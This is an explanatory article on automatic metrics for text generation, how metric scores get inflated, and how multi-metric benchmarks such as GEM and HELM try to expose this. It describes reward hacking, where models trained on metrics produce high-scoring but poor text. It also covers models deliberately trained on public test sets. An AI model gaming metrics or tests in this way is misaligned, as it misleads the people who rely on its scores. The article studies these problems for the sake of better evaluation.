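# Multi-metric and living benchmarks for text generation, and whether they resist metric gaming

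## What are text-generation metrics, and what does it mean to game one?

Text generation, or natural language generation, is the automatic production of readable text from an input, such as a summary of a news article, a translation of a sentence, a description of a data table or a reply in a conversation. A metric is an automatic procedure that scores the quality of a text or of a whole system. A benchmark combines a set of test inputs with one or more metrics so that different teams can compare their systems on the same terms. *The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a "living" benchmark for text generation, with many datasets, many metrics and planned regular updates, partly because a single score can rise while the text gets no better. Whether that design makes scores harder to inflate depends on what the metrics measure and how developers use them.

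Generated text is harder to mark than an arithmetic test because it has no single right answer. As Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao point out in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a dialogue system can give several sensible replies to the same message, and a document has many good summaries. The qualities readers want can also conflict. A system that summarizes an article by copying its opening sentence does well on faithfulness, fluency and naturalness but leaves out most of the news.

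The surest way to find out whether a text is good is to ask people to rate it or to choose between it and another text. Such studies are slow and expensive, and their results are hard to compare because research groups run them so differently. In one sample of papers that Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite, only 57% reported how many people took part. Developers therefore rely on automatic metrics for daily work.

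### Four kinds of metric

A lexical metric counts the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. BLEU, a translation metric, measures the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. chrF counts runs of characters instead, so "walked" gets partial credit against "walking". ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), is the standard metric for summaries. It was still the most widely used metric in its field according to the survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025).

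ROUGE-1 works with single words. Let m be the number of matching words, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Recall R is m divided by the length of the reference, precision P is m divided by the length of the output, and the score is usually their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday", and two systems produce these summaries:

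| Summary | Matching words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday. (false) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Councillors voted on Monday to build another bridge. (true) | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |

The false summary scores much higher than the true one because the one word that reverses its meaning counts no more than "the". Longer n-grams do not help. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, the false summary scores 5/7 and the true one scores 1/7.

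Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, measured how well ROUGE scores match human judgements of factual consistency. Three people checked every sentence of 235 machine summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles against the article. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.29 with ROUGE-1 and 0.18 with ROUGE-2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries with freer wording, the correlations fell to 0.13 and 0.09. Current summarisers make fewer factual errors than those of 2020, but ROUGE is still calculated the same way. ROUGE can also underrate good summaries. As *ROUGE 2.0* (2018) explains, a recall of 0.30 shows only that the summary contains 30% of the reference's words, and a good summary may use different ones.

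A learned metric replaces counting with a neural network trained to predict human ratings. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors (lists of numbers that encode meaning) and computes a score from all three. Its developers trained it on ratings of translations from earlier competitions. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and adds training on human ratings from 2015 to 2023. Learned metrics can give similar credit to "approved" and "voted for", but nobody can tell from the network why one text outscores another. The network may also have learned to reward features that merely accompanied high ratings in the past.

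Quality estimation (QE) metrics take only the source text and the translation, with no reference. CometKiwi, which is related to COMET-22 and has the same training data, is one example. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post present a QE metric that takes two translations of the same source and predicts which is better and by how much. Most QE metrics are also learned metrics. Because they need no human-written reference, a developer can run them on any input, even while a translation system is serving users.

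An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. Some judges give only a number. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a more elaborate design called TransRubric. The judge goes through a list of criteria, labels each error by type (an omission, a wrong term, an ignored instruction) and severity, and then gives a score out of 100. The team averages the scores of two judge models for its main results.

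### Checking a metric against people

The main venue for testing metrics is WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Research teams submit translation systems, annotators rate the output, and other teams submit metrics that try to reproduce the ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's two rating methods. For most languages, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they marked the errors in a translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For two language pairs, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the score is calculated from the marked errors, generally by deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

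A metric can agree with these ratings at the system level or the segment level. At the system level, it should rank whole systems as people do. For each pair of systems, the organisers compute a p-value for the claim that one is better than the other, once from the human scores (p_h) and once from the metric's (p_m). They then average 1 − |p_h − p_m| over all pairs to get soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if the metric's scores support the same conclusions as the human scores, with the same confidence. At the segment level, where a segment is one sentence or paragraph, the metric should identify the better of two translations of the same source, or a tie.

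The table gives results for one or two metrics of each kind. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from the competition's findings as *Hy-MT3* reproduces them. The organisers changed the languages and the segment-level formula between the two years, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Metric | Kind | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
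|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | lexical | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | QE | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges now lead at both levels. The good performance of chrF, a simple character count, surprised the organisers in 2025. They suggested harder and longer source texts and a wider spread of languages as possible causes. chrF also depends heavily on its reference. Its system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower for languages with poor human references than for those with excellent ones. WMT (2026) announced that its 2026 references would be machine translations corrected by people or selected by software.

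Lavie and colleagues also ran two dummy metrics as a control. One takes only the source text, so it cannot distinguish between systems, and its system-level score of 0.509 serves as a floor. CometKiwi scored only slightly higher, at 0.526. A small part of that weakness came from metric interference, the use of the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. The other dummy takes only the translation, so it cannot check the meaning against the source or a reference. It scored 0.572 for systems and 0.494 for segments, higher than CometKiwi on both. A metric can evidently agree with people reasonably well based only on how a translation reads.

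System-level agreement is easier to reach because averaging reduces noise. If a metric is off by 15 points on a typical text, and the errors are independent, its average over 400 texts is off by about 15/√400, or 0.75 points. Averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction on every text. In the 2025 competition, some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic, which affected their whole output. A second human annotator identified the disastrous translations into Serbian with an accuracy (F1) of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, 55% for CometKiwi and 17% for chrF.

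Human scores are an unreliable standard for single texts. The Hunyuan team asked ten annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points. Experts then revised those scores to make a gold standard. The annotators agreed with it about which of two translations was better in 54.7% of pairs on average, and TransRubric agreed in 59.9%. TransRubric's scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 3 points over ten runs, though a judge can be consistently wrong.

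### How a metric gets into a system

Developers can exploit a metric mainly because its scores do more than measure finished systems. The scores also influence how systems are built, in four ways.

The most common case is choosing among models. A developer trains twenty versions, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A small lead may not reflect better quality. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points gives 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but that a gap of 3.0 points is needed for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. A gain between these two sizes is reliable as a gain in BLEU but doubtful as a gain in quality. Score differences are even less informative on easy test sets. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a team at the AI company Cohere used human ratings to show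 that WMT's 2024 test set is nearly solved for widely spoken languages. Real errors on it have become rare, and differences on xCOMET, another learned metric, depend more on which words the metric happens to score highly.

Developers also use metrics to filter training data. For example, a developer can run a QE metric over millions of sentence pairs from the web and discard every pair that scores below some threshold. A model trained on the remaining pairs picks up whatever else high-scoring text has in common. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) adds that developers commonly use metrics to produce training data for reward models, whose scores steer the training of other models, and pay little attention to which metrics they use.

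The third route leaves the model alone and changes which of its outputs the user receives. In reranking, the system generates several candidates, a metric scores each one, and the system returns the highest. Take the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um halb neun ab", which means that the train leaves at half past eight, and these candidates:

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
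| The train leaves at 8:30. | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The train departs at 8:30. | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The train leaves at 9:30. (wrong) | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.7 |

If a QE metric gives the three candidates 0.84, 0.81 and 0.86, reranking returns the third, which has the wrong time. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric that compares two texts, and treats each candidate as a reference for the others. From a set C of candidates, it returns the y with the highest average similarity u(y, y′) to the remaining candidates y′. In the table, u is the share of common words, and the first candidate wins. MBR relies on independent attempts at a translation agreeing on what is right and differing in their mistakes, but they can also share a mistake. If the second candidate had been "The train departs at 9:30", the two wrong versions would have raised each other's scores, and "The train leaves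 at 9:30" would have won with an average similarity of 0.8.

Using a metric to pick outputs works when the metric fits the task. Wang and colleagues' metric generates questions about a summary and compares a model's answers based on the summary with its answers based on the source. They tested it on 373 article sentences, each paired with one true and one false summary sentence, and it picked the true one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice is harder when every candidate is decent. *In the Blind* (2026) studied translations from WMT's 2025 competition and found that MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET agreed with human preference between two translations only 56% to 58% of the time. Among just the translations that people had rated best for each paragraph, the correlation between metric and human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi.

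Finally, a metric can serve as the reward in training. The model writes outputs, the metric scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Gehrmann explains that this removes a mismatch between ordinary training, which teaches a model to predict the next word of a human text, and evaluation, which uses a metric to score the whole output. From about 2016, researchers did this with lexical metrics in translation, image captioning and summarisation. Some of the resulting models produced text that scored very well and was full of relevant words but was not fluent. Researchers responded by mixing the reward with the ordinary training objective, and later by switching to metrics that compare meanings, which reduced the problem significantly. They tested BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020, at WMT that year and were studying it as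 a reward by 2021. Current language models mostly learn from reward models, often trained on human preferences. These also have weaknesses, and researchers have found that they can favour longer answers, more confident answers, and style over content.

### What counts as gaming

Metric gaming means raising a metric's score by more than the text's quality has risen. A score is s = q + e, where q is the quality that careful human raters would find, on the same scale, and e is the metric's error. A change to a system moves the score by Δs = Δq + Δe, and any positive Δe is gaming. If a new version scores four points higher but raters find only one point of improvement, the other three points are gaming, even though the text did improve.

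The false summary about the bridge scored too high on ROUGE-1 by accident, which shows that the metric is inaccurate but not that it was gamed. Gaming begins when some procedure, such as reranking by ROUGE or training on it, produces such texts more often because they score well. When the metric is a training reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. The general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Formal versions of the law distinguish the different ways the link between score and quality can fail.

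Gaming a metric does not require bad intent. Suppose a developer has twenty equally good versions of a model, and the metric's errors follow a normal distribution. On average, the best-scoring version's score will overstate its quality by about 1.9 standard deviations of the error, simply because it is the highest of twenty. Intent also varies when teams exploit a known flaw in a metric. Gehrmann and colleagues note that ROUGE tends to favour systems that write longer summaries. A team that knows this and pads its summaries before a competition is cheating. Another team may train on ROUGE and end up with a model that writes long summaries without intending to. Both teams could produce the same summaries and get the same scores, but a rule against cheating would apply only to the first.

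## Why score a system on several datasets and several metrics?

A team that pads its summaries to score well on ROUGE would lose points on a measure of brevity. This example combines three arguments for using more than one metric, and each could hold while the others fail. The coverage argument is that good text needs several qualities, such as faithfulness, fluency, variety and brevity, and a single score can rise while one of them gets worse. The reliability argument is that every metric works for some tasks and languages and fails for others, so nobody should rely on just one. The gaming argument is that a trick that raises one metric should leave the others flat or lower them, which makes the trick visible.

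### Coverage

The coverage argument holds only if qualities can conflict, users care about the one that gets worse, and some metric can measure it. Supporting the argument requires evidence of a change to a system that improves one quality and damages another.

Lowering a language model's temperature is such a change. The model draws each word from a probability distribution, and at temperature t it draws a word of original probability p with probability proportional to p^(1/t). At t = 0.7, a word that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable, so the output becomes safer and less varied.

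Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, measured quality and diversity on one scale. For each task, they took 100 human sentences and 100 model sentences and asked 20 people to rate how typical each one was. They then used a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Their score is twice the classifier's error rate, so it ranges from 0, when the classifier is always right, to 1, when it can only guess. For the quality score Q, the classifier uses only the human ratings. For the overall score, it also uses the probability the model gives to each sentence, which exposes human sentences that the model would almost never write. Diversity is 1 + overall − Q.

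| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news stories | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines for news stories | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Human ratings alone would suggest that the lower temperature greatly improved both systems, but raters see one sentence at a time and cannot tell what a model never writes. The loss of diversity may not matter to an editor who needs one headline, but it probably will to a person who talks to the same chatbot every day. Hashimoto and colleagues also criticise researchers' common practice of measuring diversity on a model's random samples and quality on the output of a more cautious search procedure. The two good scores then belong to different systems, and a trade-off between quality and diversity is visible only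 when both are measured on the same outputs.

A more extreme example comes from diffusion language models, which start from a corrupted sequence and revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually cannot calculate the probability that such a model gives to a text, so they score its samples with another language model, typically GPT-2 Large. Generative perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under that scorer, and lower is better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out what this measures. If G is the distribution of generated texts, R is the scorer's distribution and L is the text length, then

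log(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + KL(G‖R)] / L.

KL(G‖R) measures how far the distribution of generated texts is from the scorer's distribution. H(G) is the generator's entropy, or roughly how varied its texts are. The score therefore improves when the texts become more predictable to the scorer or less varied. A generator gets the best possible score by always producing the one text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

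Franca and Tong built four training-free generators to show that the problem is practical. Periodic-400 repeats the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so it produces the same nonsense every time. Mirror-5000 draws common tokens at random for half the text and then repeats that half. The table compares them with human web text and two trained models. Token entropy measures the variety of tokens within each text, Self-BLEU measures the overlap between a system's own texts, and MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones.

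| Source | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Token entropy (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (trained) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M (trained) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

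Periodic-400 produces nonsense, yet its generative perplexity nearly matches that of CoBit-M, the best of the twelve trained models on that metric. On a second dataset, of short news texts, a similar generator had a perplexity of 29.4, better than the 56.9 of real text. Other metrics detect the nonsense, but no single measure of variety catches every case. Periodic-400 has the highest token entropy in the comparison, and Mirror-5000, another nonsense generator, has a normal Self-BLEU score. CoBit-M also ranked last among the trained models on average across six metrics that compare collections of texts. Giving it more computation per text improved its perplexity but moved its output further from human text.

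Better judges of single texts would not solve this, because the average score of a set of texts can never exceed the score of the best one. A generator that repeats its best text therefore gets the highest possible average, whether the judge is a person or a model. The most discerning of four LLM judges ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models. Franca and Tong therefore recommend a profile consisting of ratings from an LLM judge, entropy within texts and at each position across texts, and several measures of distance from human text that use different representations of the text.

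Some of the qualities that a benchmark can miss are not in the text. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) criticised leaderboards that rank models by one number. Using the economic idea of utility, they compared what raises a model's rank with what benefits its users, and found three gaps. First, higher accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it changes the ranking. If a simple model reaches 81% and the leader 92%, a small, fast model at 85% gets no credit, even though many users would prefer it. Second, leaderboards ignore the cost of running a model. Third, robustness to unusual inputs and fairness between groups of people do not improve a model's rank. Developers still built cheaper models, because low costs have value outside leaderboards. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than the model it imitated and kept 97% of its performance.

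Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no ranking can suit all users, because users have different priorities. They recommend that leaderboards require developers to report model size, speed and energy use, and let each user choose how much each metric counts and re-rank the models.

### HELM's grid

The best-known attempt to build coverage into a benchmark is HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*; Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It evaluates language models in general, including but not limited to text generation. Its core evaluation combines 16 scenarios with seven categories of metric, and the team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Each scenario specifies a task, domain and language, such as summarising English news. The metric categories are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy),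 robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

Much of HELM's value came from testing every model on the same scenarios. Earlier publications had evaluated the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same datasets. HELM raised the average to 96.0% for 30 models, which required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

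Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so the extra metrics were partly redundant, but they revealed important exceptions. One model had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when Liang and colleagues introduced small changes such as typos. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices. Adding datasets did not make up for weak metrics. On the two standard news summarisation datasets, automatic scores largely did not reflect the differences in quality that the researchers observed between models.

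HELM was intended to be a living benchmark, and Stanford CRFM was still adding leaderboards in late 2025, including *HELM Arabic* (2025). But according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The code and old results remain available, but some scenarios may stop working as outside services change.

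### Reliability

HELM's seven columns measure different properties. Another reason to use several metrics is reliability, which means measuring the same property in several ways in case one measurement is wrong. This assumes that the metrics fail in different cases and that someone can tell which to believe when they disagree. A finding that the best metric for one task is a poor one for another would support this argument.

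In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) found such changes within a single task. Three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers compared the experts' ranking of the systems with each metric's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best metric was chrF for coherence (0.40) and relevance (0.59), ROUGE-3 for consistency (0.71), and METEOR, a lexical metric that also matches synonyms, for fluency (0.61). BERTScore, which compares words by their neural representations, reached 0.43 for relevance but only 0.04 for consistency. For consistency, ROUGE-3 put about 85% of pairs in the same order as the experts, and BERTScore about 52%. With so few systems, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in tau could easily be chance, but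 the gap between these two metrics is 0.67.

Fabbri and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-3 did well because most systems copied long passages from the article, and copied passages are both consistent and likely to match a reference. A measure of copying alone, which ignores the reference, had a tau of 0.65. ROUGE-3 could lose its advantage if newer systems paraphrase more.

The differences are larger between tasks. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) compared metrics on 11 sets of human ratings. The table gives correlations with correctness ratings for five of those sets. BLEURT and Nubia are neural metrics, and the other three are lexical.

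| Metric | Translation | Descriptions of data | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (REALSumm) | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.228 | 0.684 | 0.094 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| Nubia | 0.221 | 0.787 | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.335 |
| METEOR | 0.162 | 0.637 | 0.173 | 0.537 | 0.337 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.636 | 0.167 | 0.474 | 0.355 |
| BLEU | 0.155 | 0.613 | 0.117 | 0.376 | 0.108 |

The two neural metrics lead in translation and in descriptions of data, but METEOR beats both on summaries. Scialom and Hill suggest this is because translations of a sentence mostly resemble one another, and judging them takes little knowledge beyond the source and the reference. Summaries and answers to open questions, they argue, can be right in quite different ways and take more general knowledge to check. BLEURT was also trained on ratings of translations, so its weakness on SummEval is not very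 surprising. Comparing the columns doesn't fairly show which task is easiest to evaluate, because the rating methods and the systems also differed.

Newer metrics have not removed the problem. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best existing metric for each of five tasks. The best metric's Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.33 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies and 0.07 for travel plans. Combining a fixed set of metrics, with weights learned from each task's ratings, did worse, with correlations of 0.20 for chatbot replies, −0.12 for travel plans and −0.21 for product descriptions. The travel and product datasets had only 72 and 100 examples, too few to learn good weights, but developers of a new application often have no more than that. Ryan and colleagues got 0.37 and 0.38 on these two tasks by having a language model write new criteria for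 each and combining them with existing metrics. With a different model as judge, the correlation for travel plans was −0.03.

These results only partly support the reliability argument. Relying on a single metric is risky, but using more helps only if at least one suits the task. A benchmark with ten metrics can reveal that they disagree, but only human ratings can show which one suits the task.

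### Resistance to gaming

The argument about gaming needs stronger assumptions. Gaming a metric increases its error. Other metrics expose this if their errors do not rise too, which requires that they have different weaknesses and that the developer has not also optimised them. Testing this involves tuning a system to some metrics and comparing its gains on those with its gains on other metrics and in human ratings, because differences in how metrics rank systems are not enough evidence.

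Periodic-400 shows that adding a metric can expose gaming, but also that a system can game two metrics at once. Researchers already knew that repetitive text gets a good generative perplexity, and they had begun to report token entropy beside it as a safeguard. Franca and Tong got good scores on both metrics with a list of common words. The text scored poorly on MAUVE, but they had not designed Periodic-400 to do well on that metric.

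Several metrics can also share the same weakness. Fabbri and colleagues found strong correlations among all the metrics that count overlap with a reference, so a benchmark with BLEU and four versions of ROUGE may offer little more protection than one with ROUGE alone. The same is true of newer measures. Franca and Tong used the same neural network to represent texts for MAUVE and three other measures of distance from human text, and the four measures ranked models almost identically. When they changed the network, one model dropped from second place to ninth.

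Adding datasets also offers limited protection against gaming when the test items are public, because a developer willing to train on one public test set can train on several. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM.

### The cost of everyone choosing their own metrics

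Text generation researchers already use many metrics, but rarely the same ones. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. It counted 634 uses of automatic metrics, an average of more than six per paper that evaluated a system, under 283 different names. Grouping similar metrics still left 38 families, of which BLEU and ROUGE were the most common.

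Papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in about 77% of the uses, and cited only earlier practice in another 10%. Few of the 53 papers with both automatic and human evaluation examined whether the two agreed. Papers that report the same metric may also compute it differently. BLEU depends on settings such as how the software splits text into words, and different versions give incompatible scores, yet about 64% of the papers that used BLEU did not give implementation details. A reader often cannot tell whether a two-point lead over an older system comes from better text or different software.

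Developers who are free to choose their datasets and metrics can also game an evaluation without changing their system. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and its developers test it on ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the developers can report that one. Real metrics overlap, which lowers this chance, but developers can raise it again by trying several datasets and settings. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors explain what each metric is meant to measure and how the metrics complement one another, and publish their systems' outputs so that others can apply new metrics later. A shared benchmark such as GEM goes further by giving everyone the same datasets and metric implementations.

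## How does the GEM benchmark work?

GEM began at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where many text generation researchers agreed that their field needed a community project to measure its progress, according to ACL's *The 1st Workshop on Natural Language Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics* (2021). The design that Gehrmann and colleagues published in 2021 works like a competition, except that no team is declared the winner. Each team trains a model on some or all of GEM's datasets, generates texts for the test inputs, and submits them with a model card that describes how to replicate the model and what social harm it could do. The organisers score the texts with many metrics, collect human ratings, and publish the scores and the texts.

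### Choosing and cleaning the datasets

Anyone in the project could propose datasets, and members proposed 35. They then discussed selection criteria and filled out a survey, rating how much they wanted each dataset and answering questions such as what share of the benchmark should be non-English. The 28 respondents favoured about ten to twelve tasks, a third of them non-English. The organisers counted a positive rating as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, averaged the ratings, and looked for the most popular set of datasets that met the criteria. For example, suppose the benchmark has room for two datasets and the members want equal numbers of large and small ones. If two large datasets have a value of 10 each and a small one has a value of 5, the best choice is one large dataset and the small one.

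E2E, which asks for descriptions of restaurants, had the highest average rating (0.577), followed by XSum (0.538), which asks for news summaries. Only two of the 15 highest-rated datasets included languages other than English, so GEM needed selection criteria, in addition to the votes, to cover more languages.

Six of the final 11 datasets are for turning structured data, such as table cells or a list of facts, into text. Three are for summarizing, one for writing a virtual assistant's replies, and one for simplifying sentences. GEM's members left out translation because WMT already covered it. They also left out stories and poems because methods for evaluating creative writing are even less adequate. Excluding creative writing made GEM's scores more trustworthy, but it also means the benchmark does not test metrics on the texts that are hardest to score.

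GEM covers 18 languages, but systems write in only five of them: English, Czech, German, Spanish and Russian. All 18 appear in one dataset, WikiLingua, which pairs instructional articles with summaries. GEM tests how well systems summarize WikiLingua's Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese articles in English, and it includes 13 more languages only as training data.

The organisers modified more than half of the datasets to improve their quality. In MLSum, which contains German and Spanish news summaries, they removed duplicates and texts in the wrong language, which eliminated 0.06% of the German examples and 2.5% of the Spanish ones. XSum's reference summaries are the articles' introductory sentences, which often contain facts missing from the rest of the article. A model trained on such pairs tends to invent details, and a metric that compares outputs with these references gives faithful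 summaries lower scores for omitting the extra facts. The organisers trained a classifier on 500 pairs that people had checked for faithfulness, and kept only the pairs it rated more than 80% likely to be faithful. They re-split WikiLingua because its training and test data had overlapped across languages.

### Challenge sets

A model can do well on an ordinary test set by relying on patterns that the training and test data share. GEM therefore adds ten types of challenge sets, with about 500 inputs per set. Each set breaks one such pattern or isolates one kind of input.

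| Challenge set | Inputs | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | The same facts with a different number, such as 79 instead of 53 | WebNLG |
| Shuffled inputs | The same facts in a different order | Structured data, dialogue |
| Typing errors | "Enlish Chesp" instead of "English Cheap" | Dialogue, simplification, XSum |
| No final punctuation | The same text without its last full stop | Dialogue, simplification, XSum |
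| Back-translation | The same text after translation into another language and back | Dialogue, simplification, XSum |
| Training and validation samples | Examples that were available during development | All |
| Groups of people | Tables about people, by gender, ethnicity or nationality | ToTTo |
| Input shape | Sets of facts, by number and arrangement | WebNLG |
| Sentence complexity | Sentences, by grammatical difficulty | Simplification |
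| Covid-19 news | Articles from after the original data collection | MLSum, XSum |

For the first five types, the organisers compare a system's score with its score on the original versions of the same inputs. A large drop suggests that the system relied on something other than the meaning. Changing numbers is a good test of this in WebNLG, where the input is a set of facts about real things. Each new number is random but has the same format and a similar range, so 54 becomes a number between 0 and 100. A model that has memorised the true figure may write it anyway. The training samples also test for memorisation, because a model that has memorised its training examples will score much higher on them than on new inputs. The Covid-19 articles test how a summariser handles events that its training data could not contain, although more recent pretraining data may cover them.

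ToTTo's test set has too little data for some comparisons between groups of people. Only seven people in it have a recorded gender other than male or female. Fewer than 150 examples have a recorded ethnicity, and 128 of those are about African Americans, so the organisers could compare only African Americans with Americans in general.

Challenge sets change the inputs but not the metrics, so a metric can still miss the error that a set is designed to provoke. If a system's output matches a 20-word WebNLG reference except for the changed number, its ROUGE-1 score is still 0.95, similar to that of the false summary about the bridge. Detecting errors in changed numbers therefore requires a metric that checks facts or a person who reads the outputs.

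### The metrics

GEM's metrics fall into five groups. The lexical group includes BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE. One of these, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the generated text and the reference. The semantic group includes BERTScore and BLEURT. For faithfulness, GEM uses QuestEval, a question-answering metric like that of Wang and colleagues, and NUBIA, which combines several measures, such as similarity and whether one text implies the other.

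The diversity metrics do not use references. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number, and Unique-n is the number of n-grams that occur only once in a system's entire output. If that output were "the bridge and the road", Distinct-1 would be 0.8, because it has four different words out of five, and Unique-1 would be 3, because three words occur once. The group also includes entropy and the average share of different words in stretches of 100 words.

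The last group describes a system's number of parameters, vocabulary size and average output length, without rating its quality. These figures can still expose gaming. For example, a reader who sees a high ROUGE score can check whether the system's outputs are unusually long.

GEM's protection against metric gaming is weaker outside English because its version of BLEURT works only for English. The first results for Czech, German, Spanish and Russian therefore use only lexical metrics and BERTScore to compare outputs with references. The first results, which cover the organisers' own baseline systems, include no faithfulness scores in any language.

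### A display instead of a leaderboard

GEM's website shows results in a parallel-coordinates plot instead of a traditional leaderboard, and systems get no overall score. Gehrmann and colleagues wanted to replace conclusions like "System Foo performs the best" with more specific ones, such as that a system improves on one type of metric for one type of challenge and performs the same on the rest. In the plot, each metric has a vertical axis, and each system's result on a dataset is a line that crosses every axis at its score on that metric. A user can select part of an axis, such as the highest BLEURT scores, to see how the same results score on the other metrics. A system that does well on one metric at the expense of others appears as a line with a sharp peak.

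A single score would hide some of what the baseline results on E2E show. BART and T5 are pretrained language models, the LSTM is an older type of neural network, and TGen is a system designed for dialogue. All scores come from the validation data, because the organisers had not yet released the test sets.

| Metric | LSTM | TGen | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.394 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.369 |
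| ROUGE-1 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| ROUGE-2 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.9 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| BLEU | 46.9 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| BLEURT | 0.252 | 0.412 | 0.190 | 0.384 |

The first six metrics rank the systems in the same order, with T5 last. BLEURT puts T5 second and the LSTM third. It agrees with the other metrics on only three of the six pairs of systems, which is what a random ranking would achieve on average.

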